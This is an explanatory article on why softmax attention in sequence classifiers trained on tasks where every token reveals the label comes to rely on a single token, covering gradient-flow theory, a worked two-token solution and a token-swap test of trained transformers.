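# Uneven reliance on tokens in sequence classifiers when any single token reveals the label

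## What is a task in which any single token gives away the label?

A sequence classifier assigns a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Most modern classifiers are neural networks that use attention, which averages over the tokens with learned weights. Sometimes several tokens are equally good evidence for the label, but the trained classifier's answer depends on just one of them. This uneven reliance is easiest to see in tasks where every token is enough on its own to identify the label.

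Language identification is nearly a task in which any single token gives away the label. Almost any word of a Finnish sentence shows that the sentence is Finnish, so a program could identify the language of a ten-word sentence by weighing all ten words or by using only the fourth. But real languages share names and loanwords, so some words don't settle the label. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) therefore built an artificial version without this overlap in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, and used it to test a mathematical result about how attention behaves under training.

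### The task

Take a vocabulary and split it into K groups of equal size, with no word in two groups. To make one example, choose a label k and draw n tokens at random from group k. The label of the resulting sequence is k. Call a task single-token-sufficient if, as here, each token of the input determines the label by itself. A toy version with four labels and sixteen invented words looks like this:

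| Label | Words in the group |
|---|---|
| 1 | bralo, tisk, sempa, okkin |
| 2 | dunt, feshi, lorim, pazz |
| 3 | grell, nomu, hisp, quend |
| 4 | yabe, corlo, ziffa, munth |

The input "tisk okkin bralo" has label 1, and any one of its three words is enough to determine that. Word order is irrelevant, so Varre and colleagues give their models no information about position. They use four labels and vocabularies of 41, 81 or 161 entries, which is consistent with 10, 20 or 40 words per label plus one special token. Their training set holds 10,000 sequences of about ten words each. Even with the largest vocabulary, the average word appears about 600 times, so rarity would not explain a failure to learn it.

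No sequence in the task mixes words from different groups. Sixteen words in three places make 4,096 possible strings, but only 256 of them obey this rule. With K groups and n words per string, the share that obeys it is K to the power 1 − n, so with four groups and ten words it is one string in 262,144. The task does not define a label for the other strings, such as "tisk okkin dunt".

Much of the theory of attention studies the opposite situation, where few tokens are useful. In *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024), the output depends on a single token whose position varies from input to input. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) considers a weak signal present in only a few tokens of a long sequence, and proves that attention can work with a much weaker signal than a linear classifier needs. In *Attention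 with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) call a token "completely positive" if it occurs only in sequences with the positive label. Their convergence theorem assumes that each sequence has exactly one completely positive or completely negative token and that the rest are irrelevant. Concentrating attention on one token is appropriate for such data, but a single-token-sufficient task gives no reason to do so, because every token reveals the label.

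At the opposite extreme are tasks in which no single feature carries any information about the label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defines this class and argues that genuine language understanding belongs to it, since "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic review. If such a task has two labels, each has a probability of one half whichever feature one looks at. Deciding whether two coin flips match is an example. Ordinary text falls somewhere between the two extremes.

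### A one-layer attention classifier

The smallest model that can show uneven reliance has one layer and one attention head, which runs the averaging operation once. The model works in five steps.

1. **Embedding.** The model looks up a learned vector for each token. It also appends a CLS token (short for "classification") to every input. This extra token is always the same, so it carries no information about the label. It serves as the place where the model collects what it needs from the words.
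2. **Score.** The model computes one vector from the CLS token, the query, and one from each word, the key. The dot product of query and key is that word's attention score, written a_i for word i.
3. **Softmax.** The model exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total: $s_i = e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$. The results are the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Equal scores give a third each, and scores of 10, 0 and 0 leave practically everything with the first word.
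4. **Weighted average.** Each word also has a value vector $v_i$, which holds what the word contributes to the output. The head returns $\sum_i s_i v_i$.
5. **Prediction.** A final linear layer turns this average into K numbers, one per label, and the largest number wins.

For two labels, Wu and colleagues compress all this into one line:

$$f(X) = \frac{\sum_i \exp(p^\top E_{x_i})\, E_{x_i}^\top v}{\sum_j \exp(p^\top E_{x_j})}$$

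Here $E_{x_i}$ is the embedding of word i, p is the embedding of the CLS token, and v is a fixed output vector. The sign of f gives the label. In either form, the model averages the words' value vectors, using the softmax of their scores as weights. Full transformers add more heads, more layers and further processing between them, but the core is this product of values and softmax weights.

### Every attention map can solve it

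Suppose the model has learned a sensible value vector for every word, meaning that each word of group k, sent alone through the final layer, makes label k win. Then the weights no longer matter. Take any rival label j and let $m_i$ be the margin by which word i favours k over j. The last layer is linear, so the margin for the whole input is $\sum_i s_i m_i$, a weighted average of positive numbers, which is positive. Weights of a third each give the right answer, and so do weights of 1, 0 and 0. (The one exception is trivial. If the CLS token put all the weight on itself, no word would enter the average.)

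A classifier with concentrated attention can be accurate without learning useful value vectors for every word. Suppose each group has ten words, each input is ten random draws with replacement from one group, and an attention head gives all its weight to the highest-scoring word present. The group's five lowest-scoring words decide the output only when all ten draws fall among them, which happens in one of 1,024 inputs on average. Accuracy would therefore be at least 99.9% even if the value vectors of those five words were noise.

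Very different classifiers can therefore get a high test score. Suppose classifier A weighs all words equally, while classifier B uses only the word in the input that it scores highest. The two agree on every legal input. But on "tisk okkin dunt", which is not legal, A answers 1 because two of the three words indicate 1, and B answers 2 because it scores "dunt" highest.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the general problem with a toy set of images of stars and moons. A classifier could sort the images by shape, number of white pixels or object location, and a test on images from the same source as the training data cannot show which rule it uses. The test needs data from outside that source, which Varre and colleagues create by exchanging single tokens between sequences with different labels. They also show why training with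 softmax attention tends to favour B over A.

### Informativeness, attention and influence

Calling "dunt" the "most important" word for classifier B conflates three quantities that can differ completely.

*Informativeness* is a property of the data, not the model. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish two kinds. Marginal relevance is the mutual information between a feature and the label, or how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Conditional relevance is the information the feature adds when all the others are already known. With four equally common labels, every word in the toy task has a marginal relevance of 2 bits, the maximum possible, and a conditional relevance of zero. All the words tie on both measures, so informativeness can't explain why one of them ends up determining the classifier's output.

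*Attention* is a number inside the model, the weight from step 3. It is an imperfect stand-in for importance because a large weight on a tiny value vector contributes little. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) show that a token's share of the head's output is exactly its attention weight, times the length of its value vector relative to the output, times the cosine of the angle between the two. A token with weight 0.9 and relative length 0.1 therefore contributes less than one with weight 0.1 and relative length 2, if both point the same way as the output. If the cosine is negative, the token's contribution opposes the output. When they deleted tokens from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention weight was the worst of four measures at predicting which deletions would hurt performance.

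*Influence* is how much the output changes when the token is replaced or removed, and it is a property of the trained model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a measure of this called model reliance, which is the model's error after shuffling one variable's values across examples, divided by its original error. If a classifier is almost never wrong, its original error is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large, so the difference between the two errors, which the paper mentions as an alternative, suits this task better.

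A token's influence also depends on what replaces it. Replacing "tisk" with "okkin" leaves an input that still belongs to label 1, so a perfect classifier gives the same answer, whatever its attention looks like. Only a token from another group can change the prediction, and that replacement always produces a string outside the task. The uneven reliance therefore affects predicted labels only on inputs that ordinary testing doesn't cover.

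In a one-layer, one-head model whose value vectors are of similar strength, tokens that receive more attention will also have more influence on the prediction. This may not hold in other models, so it needs to be checked for each one.

### Why "shortcut-like" and not simply a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail under more challenging conditions. In their standard example, a network recognises cows by the grass under them and misses a cow on a beach. The network relies on grass because it appeared with cows in the photographs, even though it is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

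The words in a single-token-sufficient task are not spurious cues like grass in photos of cows. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, call part of the input spurious if it adds information about the target beyond what the core part supplies during training, but adds none once the model is in use. In the toy task, no word ever adds information to what the others supply, so none is spurious. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, point out that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers stress failure on new data, others the lack of a causal link and others fragility under small perturbations. Li, Gai and Zhang propose a definition for two-label problems and prove that, under it, a feature that matches the label on every input cannot be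 a shortcut relative to any other feature. This rules out both the group of the first word and the group of the second, since each matches the label on every input.

The rule "answer by the top-scoring word and disregard the rest" resembles a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which networks call a cat an elephant because its outline is filled with elephant-skin texture. Texture is a real attribute of animals, but the networks go wrong by treating it as the whole definition. Geirhos and colleagues add that disregarding evidence can be useful, as when a network recognises an object wherever it is in the picture.

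Whether the rule does harm depends on the correct label for a mixed string, and choosing that label requires an extra assumption. Eisenstein (2022) warns in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a word can be informative about a label even if changing the word would not change the true label. For example, "pizza" may be a sign of a good review because reviewers like pizza, but replacing it with "movie" does not make the review less positive. In the artificial task, the label is chosen first and the words are generated from it. On that reading, a word associated with another label is a transmission error, and the original label is still correct.

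Suppose noise replaces each of ten words, independently and with probability 5%, with a word from a wrong group. A classifier that relies on one word will be wrong about 5% of the time. One that weighs ten equally strong words equally can be wrong only if at least five of them are bad, which happens in fewer than one input in 10,000. The two classifiers make the same predictions on clean data, but their accuracy differs when inputs contain misspellings, scanning errors, or an English film title inside a Finnish sentence, or when an adversary can plant one word.

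Unlike a wrong word, which is dangerous for this kind of classifier, a missing word is mostly harmless. If the dominant word is missing, the softmax distributes its weight among the remaining words. The word with the next-highest score then has the most influence, and it points to the same label.

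## Why does training with softmax attention put most of the weight on one token?

When any single token reveals the label, each one would serve a classifier equally well, so a preference for one must come from training. Training adjusts a token's attention weight and its value vector at the same time, and growth in either speeds up growth in the other. This feedback loop widens a token's tiny initial lead over the rest. Varre and colleagues prove this for a simplified attention head.

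### The value-softmax model

The value-softmax model has a single input with n tokens, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Token i has a score $a_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The attention head turns the scores into weights $s_i$ with the softmax and returns the weighted average $o = \sum_i s_i v_i$. The model is named after the matrix form of this output, V softmax(a), where the columns of V are the value vectors. It has no queries, keys or embeddings, and training can change every score and value vector freely.

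The right label corresponds to a fixed direction w, a vector of length 1. The further the output o extends along w, the higher the probability the model gives the right label. This distance is the margin, $m = w \cdot o$. The logistic loss, the usual training objective for two labels, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. It falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.05 at a margin of 3, but never reaches zero.

A value vector affects the loss only through its component along w. This component, the value projection $u_i = w \cdot v_i$, measures how strongly token i supports the right label on its own. The margin is the weighted average $m = \sum_i s_i u_i$.

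Varre and colleagues study training as gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small and the parameters slide continuously downhill. How fast each parameter moves depends on how much it changes the margin:

- **Values.** The vector $v_i$ enters the output multiplied by $s_i$. Moving it along w therefore raises the margin in proportion to $s_i$.
- **Scores.** Raising $a_i$ gives token i more weight and takes that weight from all tokens in proportion to what they hold. The margin gains $s_i u_i$ and loses $s_i m$.

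Multiplying both by the slope of the loss gives the equations of the model:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma\, s_i, \qquad \frac{da_i}{dt} = \gamma\, s_i\,(u_i - m), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The factor γ is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong label, so everything slows down as training succeeds. (Some displayed versions of these equations in the paper have a stray minus sign. The derivation gives a plus, and with a minus the loss would rise.)

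### How a small lead grows

Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and value projections of 2, 1 and 1. The margin is the weighted average of the value projections, 1.5. Leaving out the common factor γ, the value projections rise at rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the projection of the token with the most weight grows fastest. The scores change at rates of +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. All three tokens point to the right label, but the second and third lose attention because their value projections are below the weighted average.

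The larger weight makes the first token's value projection grow even faster, so the projection rises further above the average and the token's score increases again. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, independently derived the same loop for a complete attention head with queries, keys and many positions. In their version, a token's score rises if its value vector reduces the loss more than the attention-weighted average does, and each value vector is updated in the direction that reduces the loss at the positions that attend to it. When they simulated a small head with five positions and random labels, attention concentrated on a few positions within about 100 steps.

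The loop needs both the scores and the $u_i$ to change during training. If the scores are frozen at equal values, every $u_i$ rises at the same rate and the initial gaps between them stay the same. The loss still goes to zero, so the model can learn the task with uniform attention.

If the values are frozen instead, the weight still shifts to whichever token has the largest value projection. Earlier theory covers this case. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) trains an attention vector with a fixed output vector and proves that it converges to selecting one token per input. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) trains key and query matrices with a fixed prediction layer and finds that attention separates the "optimal token" from the others. Fixed values determine the best token before training starts, whereas in the value-softmax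 model any token could become the best one, and training determines which one does.

Concentrating attention on one token also helps the optimiser increase the margin. For value vectors of a given total size (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), the largest possible margin is that size times $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$. This factor is 1 if one token has all the weight, but only 0.32 if ten tokens share it equally. Updates to the value vectors also raise the margin faster, at the rate $\gamma \sum_i s_i^2$, which is ten times higher with one token than with ten equally weighted ones. Gradient descent follows the locally steepest decrease in the loss, and the loss does not penalise ignoring the other nine informative tokens.

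### The comparison with natural selection

Varre and colleagues liken these equations to replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection. If $x_i$ is the share of a population that belongs to type i, and $f_i$ is that type's fitness, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average fitness of the population. Types that are fitter than average spread and the others decline. The score equation has the same right-hand side, with attention weight as the share and value projection as the fitness.

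The analogy with the replicator equation is loose. In that equation, a type's fitness may be constant or may depend on the current make-up of the population. Here a token's fitness builds up over time, and faster the larger its share, as if a type of animal became better adapted the longer it stayed common. This feedback turns a slight lead into a runaway one.

The other difference is that the equation describes the score, which the softmax then turns into a weight, and this step adds a second factor of $s_i$. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) analysed this factor in reinforcement learning, where a softmax often sets the probabilities of a system's actions. They showed that it makes an option with low probability very slow to recover. In one of their examples, the opponent in a coin-matching game switches from heads to tails after 40% of the rounds, and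 the softmax learner reacts slowly because it has almost stopped playing tails. By the same arithmetic, once a token has lost its attention weight, the weight falls further only slowly, and it would also recover slowly if the token became useful again.

The extra factor can favour the leader even when fitness is fixed. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) considered a mixture of fixed behaviours whose softmax weights reinforcement learning adjusts. Under true replicator dynamics, the ratio between the weights of two equally good behaviours stays constant. Under the softmax gradient, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller grows for as long as some worse behaviour remains in the mixture, while the difference between the two behaviours' values of $e^{-a}$ stays constant. If these values start at 0.5 and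 1, the ratio of the weights starts at 2 and reaches 3 once both values have fallen by 0.25.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether one of the equally good behaviours eventually gets all the weight. If all the behaviours were equally good, no score would change. So the softmax alone does not explain why one of several equally informative tokens should get all the weight; the values also have to be trainable.

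### What the theorems guarantee

Varre and colleagues start with equal scores for all tokens, so each has weight 1/n, and with value projections that all differ. Initializing V randomly would make them differ. The tokens are numbered so that $u_0$ is the largest.

Their Theorem 3.2 states that the order of the tokens by value projection never changes, and that their weights follow the same order from the first moment of training. The token that starts with the largest value projection therefore keeps it and also gets the largest weight. The gaps between the value projections keep growing.

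The proof follows two tokens i and j, with i ahead. It replaces each score by $e^{-a}$, which makes the awkward average m cancel out. With $Z = \sum_k e^{a_k}$, the two gaps obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-a_j} - e^{-a_i}\right) = \frac{\gamma}{Z}\,(u_i - u_j), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,(u_i - u_j) = \frac{\gamma}{Z}\left(e^{a_i} - e^{a_j}\right)$$

Each gap grows while the other is positive. The score gap starts at zero and the value gap starts positive, so the score gap opens and then begins to widen the value gap. The proof that neither gap can close again uses their product, which starts at zero and always increases. If either gap closed, the product would have to return to zero.

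Theorem 3.3 concerns the end of training. The loss goes to zero, the weight of token 0 tends to 1, and every other weight tends to 0. Let δ be the smallest gap between any two value projections at the start, and let Γ(t) be the total of γ over time up to t, which one can think of as the cumulative push. Then for every other token j

$$\frac{s_j(t)}{s_0(t)} \le \frac{1}{1 + (\delta/n)\,\Gamma(t)}$$

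To prove this, Varre and colleagues show that the ratio $s_0/s_j$ rises at a rate of at least γδ/n. They then need to show that Γ grows without limit. It does, in proportion to log t, because the logistic loss never reaches zero and so there is always some error left to reduce.

Varre and colleagues add that the losing weights shrink on the order of $1/(\log t)^2$, and that the value projections of the losing tokens level off while $u_0$ keeps growing. Logarithmic growth is extremely slow. For ten tokens and an initial gap of 0.1, the bound on $s_j/s_0$ falls to 0.1 only when Γ reaches 900, which would take longer than any conceivable training run. The theorem therefore gives the limit of training but little information about how close a practical run gets to it.

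### Two tokens, worked through

With two tokens the equations have an exact solution, which is worked out here and does not come from the paper. The sum of the scores never changes, so write them as a and −a. Let D be the gap between the value projections and d its starting value. Let T be a rescaled time that advances at the rate $\gamma/(e^a + e^{-a})$. The two gap equations become

$$\frac{d(2\sinh a)}{dT} = D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dT} = 2\sinh a$$

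where $\sinh x = (e^x - e^{-x})/2$. Each quantity is the growth rate of the other, so both end up growing exponentially in T:

$$2\sinh a = d\,\sinh T, \qquad D = d\,\cosh T$$

The weight of the leading token is $1/(1 + e^{-2a})$. Calculating the loss also requires the sum of the value projections. This sum grows at the rate $2\cosh a$ in rescaled time, and numerical integration gives its value. The table uses d = 0.1 and initial value projections of 0.05 and −0.05.

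| Rescaled time T | Training time t | Weights | Value projections | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.05 / −0.05 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 1.08 / 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 3.56 / 2.56 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 5.76 / 3.03 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 38,000 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 10.67 / 3.25 | 0.00003 |

At T = 3, the model already gives the right label a probability of 96%, but the attention weights are only moderately uneven. More than half of the shift in weight from 0.50 to 0.98 happens after that. These changes don't affect accuracy, because the model predicts the right label from the first moment of training.

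The model also learned to predict the label from the neglected token. That token's value projection in the last row is 3.25, which by itself would give the right label a probability of 96%. Training increased both tokens' value projections together and only later moved nearly all the attention weight to one of them.

The training-time column shows how slowly the theorem's logarithm grows. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent advances t by 0.01. The leading token then reaches a weight of 0.72 after about 5,000 steps and 0.90 after 30,000, but takes nearly four million to reach 0.98. On an ordinary plot against training steps, attention would seem to settle early. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which attention stabilises while the value vectors keep improving. In the two-token case, the weights never stop changing, but the changes become too slow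 to see easily.

The two-token solution also shows that the general bound is loose. At T = 5, the bound limits the second weight to at most 0.59 times the first, but the true ratio is 0.018. Most of the concentration comes from the feedback, since the leading weight at T = 5 would be 0.62 instead of 0.98 if the value projections stayed frozen at their initial gap of 0.1.

A smaller initial gap delays the process. With d = 0.01, the weights are still only 0.67 and 0.33 when the loss has fallen to 0.006. An exact tie would last forever, because neither gap would open, but any disturbance would break it. Under the theory, the degree of concentration in a trained classifier therefore depends on how unequal the tokens were at the start and how long training continues after the task is solved.

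The leading weight also depends on how fast the value vectors learn relative to the scores. If the value vectors learn four times as fast, the leading weight is only 0.53 when the loss reaches 0.04, compared with 0.72 at equal speeds, because the loss falls before the scores have changed much. *Scan and Snap* (2023) reports a similar result for a different one-layer transformer, which predicts the next token. With the attention layer's learning rate held constant, a slower output layer leads to sparser attention.

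### Why the loss function matters

The cumulative push Γ determines how far the weights separate, and it depends on how quickly the error fades. Under logistic loss, Γ keeps growing because no finite margin brings the error to zero. Squared loss is zero when the output matches its target exactly, and Varre and colleagues prove that training with it makes the error shrink exponentially and keeps Γ finite. The weights therefore stop separating, in general well short of 1 and 0.

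In the two-token case, if the target output is w itself and the value vectors start out along w, the model follows exactly the same path under squared loss as in the table, with γ replaced by the remaining error 1 − m. But squared loss ends the path where the margin reaches 1, at about T = 1, whereas logistic loss has no such end point. The final attention weights under squared loss are 0.53 and 0.47. With a target three times as long, the path continues to T = 2.8, and the final weights are 0.69 and 0.31.

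Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, the extension of logistic loss to several labels, so training never stops pushing the attention weight toward one token. Varre and colleagues also saw polarization when they trained the model to match a target probability distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, but it was weaker than in classification.

In *Scan and Snap*'s model, one token eventually gets all the attention if the learning signal fades no faster than 1/t, because the sum of 1/t over time grows without bound. With logistic loss, the signal in the value-softmax model fades at about this threshold rate. In the last row of the table, t is about 38,000 and γ is about 1/38,000.

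Slow optimisation therefore concentrates attention more strongly, because a push that starts at the same strength but fades half as fast adds up to twice as much. Varre and colleagues tested this on regression problems with condition numbers from 1 to 5. The condition number measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions, and a high one slows gradient descent along the flat directions. As the condition number increased, training took longer and the final weights were sparser. Models may thus learn more lopsided attention on tasks that are hard to optimise than on easy ones, even under squared loss.

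### Why the softmax matters

Softmax weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. This competition appears in the score equation as the term $-m$, which compares each token with the average. The term disappears if we replace the softmax with a function that treats each score separately, such as the sigmoid (which squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1) or ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero). The score of token i then changes at a rate proportional to $u_i$ instead of $u_i - m$, so all the tokens that support the right label can gain weight at the same time.

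When sigmoid or ReLU replaces softmax, a token's lead can still reinforce itself, but the other tokens' weights grow too. Sigmoid weights cannot exceed 1, so the other tokens have time to catch up. With ReLU and positive scores, all the weights eventually grow at the same exponential rate in Γ, so the ratio between any two approaches a constant. Varre and colleagues simulated the model with both functions, under logistic and squared loss, and saw no polarization of the kind softmax produces, but they did not prove a corresponding theorem.

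Competition alone isn't enough to concentrate the weight on one token, either. Varre and colleagues also examined general normalised weights of the form $f(a_i)/\sum_j f(a_j)$, where f is an increasing function (the exponential, for softmax). They prove that training with logistic loss preserves the order of the tokens for any such f, but how strongly the weight concentrates depends on f. With f(x) = x, the weight usually doesn't all end up on one token, while with f(x) = x² it can.

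The slope of f explains much of this. The score of token i moves at a rate proportional to f′(a_i). The exponential is its own derivative, so a token with a large weight also has a fast-moving score. For f(x) = x the slope is the same everywhere, and a large weight brings no such bonus. (This choice also allows negative weights, so it is not an average in the usual sense.)

### From the model to a real classifier

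The value-softmax model has one input, and its scores are free parameters. In a real classifier, a word has the same score in every sequence that contains it. Wu and colleagues, for instance, train the word embeddings together with the CLS token, so one update changes a word's score across the whole data set. The word's attention weight also depends on the other words in each input, and its frequency affects how many updates its score gets.

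When any single token reveals the label, sharing words across sequences does not necessarily weaken the feedback loop. All the sequences with label 1 push their words in the same direction, so a word that gains weight in one of them tends to gain weight in the others too. But the proof does not cover this case, and even the word with the most weight for a label can dominate only the sequences that contain it.

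Real scores and values also come from the same embeddings, so changing one changes the other. Varre and colleagues simulated a version in which one matrix produces both. They tried several matrix sizes, and each time the weights became sparse and the winning token's vector grew without limit. This is good evidence that the effect persists when the scores can't change independently of the values, though still only for a single input.

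The proof also assumes that the error signal always points along the fixed direction w. This is exactly true with two labels and a fixed final layer. With four labels, the signal points towards the right label and away from each wrong one in proportion to its current probability, so its direction changes with those probabilities. The final layer of a classifier normally trains as well, which makes the target direction move. Varre and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and point to their regression runs with high condition numbers, where the weights still polarize even though the alignment fails.

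In the theorem, the order of the tokens never changes because gradient flow cannot jump over a tie. Training in practice takes finite steps, so a large step or a noisy batch of training examples can reverse the order while the gaps are still tiny. This affects which token gets most of the weight more than whether one does, because the feedback loop amplifies whatever lead exists afterwards.

The optimiser may have a larger effect. Most transformers train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. As a rough idealisation, suppose every parameter moves at the same constant speed, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The value projections of the two tokens then rise together and the gap between them stays constant, which removes half of the feedback loop. But the leading token's score keeps rising and the other's keeps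 falling, without slowing as the error shrinks. At a learning rate of 0.001, the leading weight would reach 0.98 after 2,000 steps, sooner than under plain gradient descent.

Existing experiments suggest that the choice of optimiser is not decisive, although they do not test this task. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) studies how the loss declines while a softmax learns a sharply peaked distribution. Its theory assumes gradient flow, but the same decline, with an exponent near one third, also appeared under Adam in most settings. In one setting Adam became unstable late in training. Other training settings still have some effect. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), changes to the learning rate, the weight decay and one of AdamW's averaging constants altered how strongly language models formed attention sinks, which are heads that put most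 of their weight on one fixed token.

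## How far can one token decide the prediction of a trained classifier?

The value-softmax model predicts that one token will gain most of the attention weight, but it has only one input and free scores. Varre and colleagues trained small transformers on the single-token-sufficient task, then swapped one word between two inputs with different labels. In the smallest softmax model, this swap easily changed the predicted label.

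### The trained models

The task is the four-label one described earlier, with 10, 20 or 40 words per label. Each model represents a token as a vector of 128 numbers. It trains for ten passes over 10,000 sequences in batches of 256, or about 400 updates. Another 1,000 sequences are used for evaluation.

The training run is short. In the two-token example above, 400 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 would leave the weights at about 0.53 and 0.47. A transformer's scores can change much faster because each update changes the embeddings, queries and keys together, and each score sums over many of their entries. The optimiser may also matter, but the paper's table of settings does not list it.

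Varre and colleagues varied the number of layers (1 or 2), the number of heads (1, 2 or 4), the learning rate (0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001) and the random seed (five per setting). They also trained models with and without an MLP (a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector after attention) and with and without LayerNorm (which rescales the vectors to a standard size).

They also compared softmax with five other ways of turning queries and keys into weights. Two apply a function to each score, one using the sigmoid and the other a shifted ELU, which is always positive. A third applies the shifted ELU to the query and the key separately before multiplying them, and a fourth passes both through small learned networks. The fifth, linear attention, uses the raw score, which may be negative. They tested each of the five with and without normalisation, which divides the weights by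 their total. The full grid of settings has 11,880 combinations.

Varre and colleagues tracked the attention scores during training for two inputs with different labels. They expected a few words to hold most of the weight, as in the theory, and they describe the trained heads as sparse in this sense.

### The exchange test

The test measures the flip rate, which is the share of trials in which exchanging one token between two inputs changes the prediction to the other input's label. With three-word inputs from the toy vocabulary, it works like this:

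1. Pick two random evaluation sequences with different labels, such as "tisk okkin bralo" (label 1) and "dunt feshi lorim" (label 2).
2. Run the model on both and find the word in each that gets the most attention from the CLS token, leaving out the CLS token itself. Suppose these are "okkin" and "dunt".
3. Exchange them, which gives "tisk dunt bralo" and "okkin feshi lorim".
4. Run the model on the two new strings. Count one flip if the first now gets label 2, and another if the second now gets label 1. A change to label 3 or 4 does not count.
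5. Repeat this for many pairs and take the average. If the model has several heads, do the same for every head in every layer and report the highest rate.

The model computes new attention weights in step 4. The weight on "dunt" depends on how its own score compares with the scores of "tisk" and "bralo", not on the weight that "okkin" had.

### Results

With one layer and one softmax head, the swap easily reversed the model's predictions. The effect gradually vanished as Varre and colleagues added heads and layers to models without an MLP or LayerNorm, using ten words per label. They attribute this to different heads concentrating on different words, though each head still concentrates on a few. They report the flip rates only in plots.

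They plot the rates for each vocabulary size, with and without an MLP and LayerNorm, but in their discussion they don't draw separate conclusions about these settings or rank the other attention functions on this test. The theory predicts lower flip rates without normalisation, because normalisation makes the words compete for weight.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this prediction indirectly. Varre and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to complete a word pair that had appeared earlier in the input. They counted the heads that put more than 90% of their weight on the first token at positions where the next token was random. Attention functions that were both positive and normalised produced more of these heads than functions that lacked either property.

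### One fixed ranking of words

In a one-layer model without positional encodings, the CLS token produces the same query for every input, and a word's key depends only on the word. Each head therefore gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed score. A word's attention weight also depends on the other words present, but a higher-scoring word always gets more weight than a lower-scoring one, so the head has in effect learned a ranking of the vocabulary.

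Wu and colleagues use the same property in their analysis of one-layer classifiers. They call the highest-scoring word in an input "selected", and treat two CLS embeddings as equivalent if both select the same words in every training sequence. In their model, doubling the CLS embedding doubles every score, which leaves the selection unchanged but gives the selected word more weight. For example, doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the selected word's weight from 0.67 to 0.87.

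Training compares words from the same group directly, because they appear together. It never compares "okkin" with "dunt", since no training sequence contains both. No training example rewards or penalises "dunt" for outscoring its new neighbours after a swap, so whether it does is a side effect of training.

### When one word outweighs nine

Suppose a one-layer, one-head model without an MLP receives ten words from one group, and every word supports its own label equally strongly. If one of them is replaced with a word from another group and all attention scores are equal, the new word has 10% of the weight and the nine original words have 90%, so the prediction stays the same.

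If the foreign word's score exceeds each of the other nine by x, its weight is $e^x/(e^x + 9)$. The weight is more than one half when x is greater than ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Score lead of the foreign word | Its weight | Combined weight of the other nine | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | unchanged |
| 1 | 23% | 77% | unchanged |
| 2 | 45% | 55% | unchanged |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | flips |
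| 5 | 94% | 6% | flips |

A single word can therefore decide the label even when attention is far from one-hot. The foreign word needs an even smaller lead if its value vector is also stronger, which is likely, because training strengthens the values of high-scoring words the most. If its value vector is three times as strong as the others, a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1, is enough.

The CLS token usually receives some of the attention too. If it receives 40%, the remaining 60% is divided among the ten words in the same proportions as before. The CLS token adds the same vector every time, which may shift the result slightly towards one label but does not change the relative weights of the words.

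A foreign word may not flip the prediction if one of the original words also has a high score. If both words score 3 and the other eight original words score 0, the foreign word has only 42% of the weight, and the prediction stays the same.

### What flip rate would complete reliance produce?

A classifier that always answers by its highest-scoring word has a flip rate between 50% and 100% when the top words of two sequences are exchanged. The rate is usually below 100% because the two words can have different scores. The word with the higher score decides the prediction in its new sequence, since it outscores every word there. The other may score lower than the second-best word of the sequence it enters, and then the prediction may not flip. A flip rate of 50% is therefore a sign of strong reliance on one word.

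When the scores of all groups are spread at random over the same range, a flip fails only if the two highest-scoring of the twenty words across the two inputs belong to the receiving sequence. The probability of this is 10/20 × 9/19, or 24%, so the flip rate is 76%. If every word of one group outscores every word of the other, exactly one of the two swaps succeeds and the rate is 50%. The percentages here and in the following sections are calculations for idealised classifiers, not measurements from the paper.

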